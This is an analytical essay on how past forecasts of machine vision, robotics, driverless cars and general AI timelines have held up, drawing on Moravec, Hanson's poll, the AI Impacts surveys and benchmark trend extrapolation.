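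Moravec was partly lucky, because he had the pace wrong. He saw computers doubling in power every year in the late 1990s, whereas Ponce's figures imply a doubling about every two years. The forecast held up because of graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and so suit vision very well. The Foresight Institute quotes Moravec as saying that a personal computer in 2008 roughly matched a 0.1-gram brain, such as a goldfish's. On his scale that is about 5 billion instructions per second, but $1,000 worth of graphics processor could already do about 500 billion calculations per second.

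### Why the hardware was not enough

In May 1976, McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had seen a flaw in the argument. In an early version of the calculation, Moravec assumed that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image. The laboratory's computer took 160 seconds per operation, so it would need about 44 hours to process one image completely.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to show a program that fully understood one photograph after two days of work, but nobody had such a program. McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even on a computer a billion times as powerful.

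This was a strong objection, but Moravec reasonably replied that fast computers would let researchers find the right program by experiment. Later events support him on this. The method that worked was learning from examples, and at 44 hours an image, a single pass through the 1.2 million training images of the ImageNet contest would have taken about 6,000 years. McCarthy also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough, but nothing since then suggests that they could.

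So computing power was necessary, but a machine also needed a way to learn and a great many examples to learn from. The retina calculation estimates only the computing needed to run a visual system that already works, and training one takes far more. Moravec expected this. He wrote in 1998 that factories might train robots on computers with 1,000 times the power of the robots' own, then copy the results into every machine, which is close to how companies now train and distribute neural networks.

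His forecasts for robots are a clearer test of whether hardware determines the rate of progress. In 2000 he wrote that intelligent robots could develop in small steps as computers improved, without great theories or insights. He predicted that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots" the size of people, with 5 billion instructions per second, that could do almost any simple chore. By his own count, personal computers had that much power in 2008. No such robot existed in 2010, and in 2026 robots still struggle to fold laundry. He was much closer about a simpler product in the same article, a small vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge, which is now common.

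### Hanson's poll of experts

Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to avoid theories of progress. From 2012 to 2017, he asked experts he met how far their own field had come in the past 20 years, as a percentage of the distance from where it started to human ability, and whether progress was speeding up. *AI Progress Estimate* lists their answers.

If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the time remaining is

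T = 20 × (1 − f) / f years.

For 5%, that is 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years. The table applies the formula to some of the answers.

| Field | Expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Pace | Time left at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,980 years |
| Early vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | About 5% | Slowing down | 380 years |
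| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 380 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 380 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 180 years |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 years |

Hanson himself guessed 5–10% for his part of the field. In 2012 he concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries.

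This has already failed badly for language. Cardie's figure implies human-level ability in about 2093, but by 2026 language models could write most of the code at leading AI companies and solve open problems in mathematics. They do not equal people in every use of language, but few would now say that the field is only a third of the way to human level, as Cardie's rate roughly implies.

Image recognition changed just as quickly while Hanson was collecting answers. At a 2012 conference, the demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found that 26.7% of its 2,247 sentences were true and only 7.9% described something important in the video. In 2026 the best models could answer about half the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which tests what can be inferred from a scene. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but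 describing what is plainly visible in a video is no longer the main difficulty.

The method's main fault is that it assumes a steady rate of progress. Suppose a field has reached 5% of human ability and its ability doubles every four years. It needs to grow 20-fold, which takes 4.3 doublings, or about 17 years, instead of the 380 years that a steady rate gives. Dollar and Legault both reported that progress was speeding up, so the steady-rate calculation contradicts their answers.

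It is also unclear what the percentages measure, because nobody knows how much work a problem requires until someone has solved it. Peter Norvig, an AI researcher, gave Hanson a more useful answer when he said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years. Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that experts couldn't count only the topics that had gone well. But this also made it easy to overlook a new approach that would replace the old one.

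Meese studies early vision in humans, so his 5% estimate probably describes how well scientists understand human sight, not how well machines see. Engineers didn't have to wait for that understanding, because neural networks learned their own early visual features from photographs.

Hanson's pessimism has held up best for robotic grasping. Robot hands are still very clumsy, so Dollar was probably right that the field had barely started in 2014. This suggests that grasping was further behind than computer vision, though it doesn't make his implied 2,000 years a good forecast.

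### Centuries of edge detection

Around 2010 an online debate about AI produced another argument for a timeline of centuries, based on a single visual task. It began with a complaint by Minsky in Daniel Crevier's history of AI. Minsky said that after the vision researcher David Marr joined MIT, the group became the most famous in the world but had the fewest results. He said its edge finders ended up slightly worse than before and that "we've lost twenty years".

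The argument was that finding edges is a tiny part of vision, and vision is a tiny part of intelligence, so if the best people in the field had made no progress on edges in 20 years, machine intelligence should take centuries. Researchers also had no standard way to score an edge finder, so they couldn't tell whether they were improving.

The reply was that edge detection is a solved building block that a programmer can write in a few hours. Recognition is the hard problem, but it had benchmarks, and some programs already matched people on them at recognising things in a quick glance. Vision is also not a tiny part of intelligence, since it takes up more of the brain's cortex than any other function.

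The critic answered that edges are easy to find only if an edge means any sharp change in brightness. A program that uses this definition on a photograph of a tree marks every ridge in the bark and may miss the outline of the trunk. The other side called this a matter of scale, because blurring the photograph removes the ridges but keeps the outline.

The critic was right about the tree. Blurring removes fine bark but keeps a broad shadow across the trunk, and a program needs information about trees and light to tell that shadow from the trunk's outline. Minsky and Papert had reached the same conclusion about blocks in 1969. The mistake was assuming that researchers had to perfect edge detection before they could move on to objects. Convolutional networks learn to detect edges and recognize objects together, so their edge detectors only have to be good enough to name the object. The point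 about benchmarks proved more important, as ImageNet showed within a few years.

### Forecasts that are still open

Some dates forecast before 2016 have not yet arrived. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2052 and 90% by 2072, assuming no global catastrophe. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 20, 100 and 200 years for the same probabilities. Rohrer called his answers wild guesses, which seems fair given that his 50% date and Finin's are about 60 years apart.

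Rohrer also said that human-level intelligence might be 20 years away once a robot showed that it could learn from its own experience in a complex and unstructured environment. Together with his middle date of 2052, this suggests that he expected such a robot in about 2032.

Whether anyone has built such a robot depends on how strictly one reads Rohrer's description. Humanoid robots can walk over many kinds of difficult ground, but they are not yet reliable across widely varying environments. A robot that got steadily better at working in an unfamiliar kitchen, without engineers retraining it, would be a more convincing case. The sign may also be less informative than Rohrer expected, because AI systems reached research level in mathematics before robots could learn this way.

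Pat Hayes, another researcher Kruel interviewed, refused to give a date. He argued that machines were already above people in some ways and below them in others, so there was no single "human level" for them to reach. He did predict that self-driving cars would probably drive far better than any human, because their attention would not wander and they would react faster. Waymo's record on city streets partly supports him, although the comparison is with average drivers, not the best ones.

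## What dates have researchers given since 2016, and how are they holding up?

Since 2016 researchers have mostly put dates on particular tasks rather than on perception as a whole. Of the three visual tasks in the best-known surveys, machines managed two about when experts expected or sooner, and the third is still in doubt. Dates for machines that must act on what they sense, such as driverless cars and laundry-folding robots, have mostly been too early.

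### Three visual tasks

The surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only four.

Three of the tasks are mainly visual. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording:

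- Grouping: "Correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes", after training on a similar labelled dataset with "completely different classes". The classes should resemble those in ImageNet.
- One image: "see only one labeled image of a new object", then recognise it in real-world scenes "to the extent that a typical human can". The example is seeing one picture of a platypus and then recognising platypuses in nature photographs.
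- New viewpoint: watch a short video and build a 3D model good enough for "a realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle". The example is a walk through a house, made from a video that took a very different path.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This makes the forecasts hard to score, because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it.

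Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three numbers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%. This was after 9.4 years, or late 2025, for recognising an object from one image (32 people), and after 11.6 years, or about the start of 2028, for producing video from a new viewpoint (42 people).

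Those figures look more precise than they are, because the two halves gave different answers:

| Task | Years until an even chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 4.5 | 50% | 75% |
| One image | 8 | 25% | 60% |
| New viewpoint | 10 | 50% | 70% |

The two ways of asking give matching dates for the new viewpoint. For grouping, one gives 2020 and the other 2026. For the single image, one gives 2024. The other gives a 25% chance after ten years and 60% after twenty, which implies an even chance after about 17 years, in 2033. Each of those two single-image dates comes from about 16 people's answers.

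AI Impacts repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2022 medians were 2025 for grouping and 2027 for the other two tasks, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that compares the surveys. In 2023 each task received about 250 estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks that researchers then expected to take more than ten years. None of the three visual tasks is on that list, so researchers gave each at least an even chance of being solved by 2033.

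Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the new-viewpoint forecast moved about 1.9 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The other two visual forecasts did not change significantly. I wouldn't make much of the difference, because the researchers ran about 40 such comparisons and a couple would look significant by chance.

### Can machines do them yet?

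| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When machines managed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 2020 | 2025 | About 2021 |
| One image | 2024 | 2027 | Not yet shown |
| New viewpoint | 2026 | 2027 | By 2025 |

The 2016 dates in this table come from the people who gave a number of years.

Alexander puts grouping in 2021, which fits the arrival of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP does not strictly meet the wording, because the question requires training on different classes from those being grouped, and CLIP's training pictures must have included many common objects, such as dogs and teapots. But the question is about what a leading lab could do if it tried, and it sets no minimum accuracy, so 2021 seems fair.

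Recognising an object from one image is the hardest milestone to judge. The best models can already find nearly every copy of a given symbol on some flat drawings, but real objects also turn, fall into shadow and disappear behind other things. Networks still do worse than people when the outline is the only clue, which suggests they would also fall short with real objects.

The platypus no longer works as a test, since any large model has been trained on many pictures of one. To replace it, researchers would have to make new objects, photograph each once, place them in ordinary rooms and gardens, and see whether models find them as often as people do. Until someone does that, the forecast of late 2025 looks slightly too early.

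The new-viewpoint task looks done. By 2025 VGGT could reconstruct a scene in 3D from ordinary images, and other systems could generate the parts the camera had missed. One of Alexander's tables dates the task to 2021, but another lists it as unmet. The difficulty is probably the unfilmed parts. If the first video never enters the kitchen, a machine can only make up a plausible one. But the task in the survey required a realistic video, which the machine could still produce if its kitchen didn't match the real one.

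### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group in late 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They analysed forecasts from 296 researchers, with an average of 36.5 forecasts per task. They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. This wording makes the forecasts easier to check but should produce later dates. Even so, the dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks they repeated from 2016.

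They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, and 41 of them gave new dates for the same tasks. Each person answered for three or four of the 32 tasks, so each task had only four or five respondents on average, and some had only one to three. One person's change of mind could move a task's date by years, so these answers are almost useless for tracking opinion about a particular visual task.

The dates from the 2016 survey depend heavily on how the answers are combined. One task was to beat professional testers at all the Atari video games, which programs usually play from the picture on the screen. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves and got 8.8 years, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each curve and got late 2033 from the same answers.

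By their account, DeepMind's program Agent57 then completed the task in March 2020, about six months after most of the 2019 group, whose date was 2024, had answered. Alexander, however, still listed the task as unmet in 2023. A forecast could therefore be five years off, thirteen years off or not yet wrong, depending on who combines the forecasters' answers and who judges the result.

### A roadmap in three-year steps

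*AI Headlines*, a Service Science blog post, gives a full timetable for what it calls "AI Solved". It links to an article about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, so it dates from October 2017 at the earliest. The timetable is based on rough calculations of how much affordable data and computing each step needs, much like Moravec's estimates for the brain. The goal is AI good enough to assist people, which the post dates to 2036–2040 and describes as "unlikely any sooner".

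Four of its eight steps are now due:

| Step | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech and images, translating | 2015 | For images, 2015 on the usual human baseline, about 2020 on a stricter one |
| Understanding video | 2018 | Naming actions in short clips, roughly on time; understanding events, not yet |
| Remembering facts | 2021 | About 2022, if answering factual questions counts |
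| Deduction | 2024 | By 2026, judging by results in mathematics |

The date for images, 2015, had already passed, so it was not a forecast. Whether the video step has been reached depends on what "understanding" means. One dataset the post links to has short clips of 101 human actions, such as playing the violin. Networks could sort these clips very well by about 2018, but a network can sort the violin clips by recognising the violin. The best models of 2026 were still far behind people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which includes questions about silent videos.

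The steps are exactly three years apart from 2015 to 2036, which suggests that the author spaced them evenly instead of estimating each one. The order has held up worse than the dates. The post puts fluent conversation in 2030, twelve years after video, but ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations in 2022, and models still misread what people in a video are doing. In the roadmap, machines have to master perception before they can talk, which turned out to be unnecessary.

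### Promises about driverless cars

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates for whole jobs and tasks that depend on sensor fusion, but none of the survey's 39 tasks is sensor fusion itself. This is reasonable, because people outside an engineering team can observe whether a car drives but not whether it has fused its sensors well.

Driverless cars are the clearest public test of fused perception, although their progress also depends on planning, cost and regulation. Company leaders, who had to persuade investors, gave the best-known dates.

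| Forecast | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to try driverless cars | By 2017 | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: large numbers of driverless cars for ride services | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors aboard |

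Brin's forecast was the best of the three. He said it would take at most five years, and it took eight, though only in a small, dry, sunny area. Musk's forecast was off by at least five years even for a small service, and the million cars he predicted have not arrived.

How late driverless cars were also depends on what counts as arrival. They reached some city streets in 2020 and freeways in 2025, then lost access to California's freeways in November 2026. They still can't drive wherever and whenever a person can, so Malik's pessimism in 2020 looks right by that standard, though it looks wrong if driving on some city streets is enough.

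Researchers in the 2016 survey were more cautious than the companies. They gave an even chance that machines would drive trucks better and more cheaply than humans within ten years, whichever way AI Impacts asked, and the combined date was 2027. With a year to go, that looks unlikely, since long-distance trucks spend most of their time on the kind of road where Waymo has had the most trouble. Researchers gave later dates for truck driving in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

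Household and building work shows the same tendency. In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by about 2022. In 2022 they expected this by 2027. Robots still struggled with crumpled shirts in 2026. The 2023 group was more cautious about a harder job, predicting that it would be 17 years before machines could install the electrical wiring in a new house.

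### The newest forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May 2026 forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

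The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a middle date of 2050. The superforecasters' middle date was 2047. Non-physical occupations include reading medical scans and checking building plans, so a system that met the definition would need reliable visual perception for such work. But 2050 is not a forecast for perception, which could reach that level decades before the rest of the system.

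The panel's forecast is even less of a guide to sensor fusion, because its definition leaves out physical work. The panel covered robotics in a separate wave. The 2023 AI Impacts survey included physical work when it asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its date was 2047, earlier than the panel's, even though the target was harder. This shows that no single year should be given much weight, although the two surveys asked different people and the panel's question requires most of its members to agree.

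The panel's short-term forecasts may already be too low. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### What benchmark curves can and cannot date

Another way to get a date is to extend a curve of test scores, which works fairly well over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. On OSWorld, the test of computer use, the best score when they made their forecasts was 24.5%. Their median forecast was 60%, and the actual result was 72.6%, about what people score.

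To compare benchmarks, it helps to convert a score p into odds, p/(1 − p). A score of 80% means odds of 4, or four right answers for each wrong one. If the odds double every d months, then after t months they are

odds = starting odds × 2^(t/d).

The table applies this to benchmarks on which scores rose quickly.

| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Months for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
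| ImageNet contest, 2012 to 2015 | 84.7% | 96.4% | 16 |
| ImageNet contest, 2015 to 2017 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 56 |
| OSWorld, during 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 4 |
| Mistakes in furniture assembly, November 2025 to September 2026 | 28% | 80% | 3 |
| BabyVision, downloadable models, January to June 2026 | 22.2% | 68.5% | 1.7 |

Models now improve much faster on visual benchmarks than they did on ImageNet, although training on similar puzzles may have raised their BabyVision scores. If progress continued at the pace seen on the furniture test, a model would go from 80% to 99.99% in less than three years, by mid-2029.

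ImageNet shows why that date is unreliable. Extending the 2012–2015 trend would have put 99.99% accuracy in early 2027, but two years later the 2015–2017 trend put it around 2055. The contest and the photographs hadn't changed, but the remaining errors were harder to remove. Some were caused by wrong labels, which a network would have to learn to reproduce to get much closer to a perfect score.

Small benchmarks also can't measure high reliability. If a system's true error rate is e, its chance of getting n independent questions all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, roughly e = 3/n. That rate is 5% for the 60 furniture photographs and 0.8% for BabyVision's 388 questions. Showing that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 questions answered without a mistake, and the questions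 would have to resemble the system's inputs in actual use.

The curves also restart at a low score whenever researchers replace a mastered benchmark with a harder one. Each climb is real progress, but nobody can tell from its speed how many more benchmarks there will be.

Good benchmark scores don't reliably predict usefulness either. Epoch AI's forecasters were close on most benchmarks but expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The real-world effect was larger than expected in that case, but smaller with driverless cars.

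### Why dates miss in both directions

As a group, the researchers surveyed in 2016 got the average pace of progress about right. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that they had expected nine tasks to be done by March 2023 and that ten were. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. They scored 0.21. Their score would have been 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far in the future, and 0.29 if the dates had been sooner by the same factor.

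On the usual scale, however, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts did only a little better, because they were poor at predicting which tasks would come first. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

In 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to recognise an object from one image in 9.4 years and prove publishable theorems in 43.4 years. In 2023 they expected machines to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Solving a long-standing problem took three years, while whether machines can recognise an object from one image is still in doubt. Researchers judged difficulty by what people find hard, a mistake Moravec had described long before.

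Some dates also seem to reflect a feeling about difficulty more than a calculation. Alexander mentions Platt's law, that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. If forecasters always gave the same distance, their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the date for the median task moved three. Among the visual tasks, the date moved 4.5 years for grouping, three for the single-image task and one for the new-viewpoint task. The 2022 group gave 2025 for grouping, which by Alexander's count machines had managed the year before the survey, so many of the forecasters can't have been keeping up with their own field.

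Experts predict dates that are too late when a new method removes the obstacle they had in mind. In 2016 they had good reason to worry that networks needed hundreds of labelled examples of each object. Training on captions made most of that labelling unnecessary, and nobody could have predicted this by extending the old trend.

Predicted dates are too early when a task looks nearly finished but its rare cases matter. A demonstration on a sunny street, Malik's "successful first step", shows that a car can handle common situations. Closed lanes, floods and hand signals come later, and each may need its own solution. A new method can help with these too, but the car still has to drive enough miles to show that the method works.

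Sometimes a forecast fails because nobody tried very hard to meet it. In 2016 experts were 90% sure that within six years a machine would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. By 2023 no machine had. Playing the game is surely easier than driving through Phoenix, but no company stood to earn billions from it.
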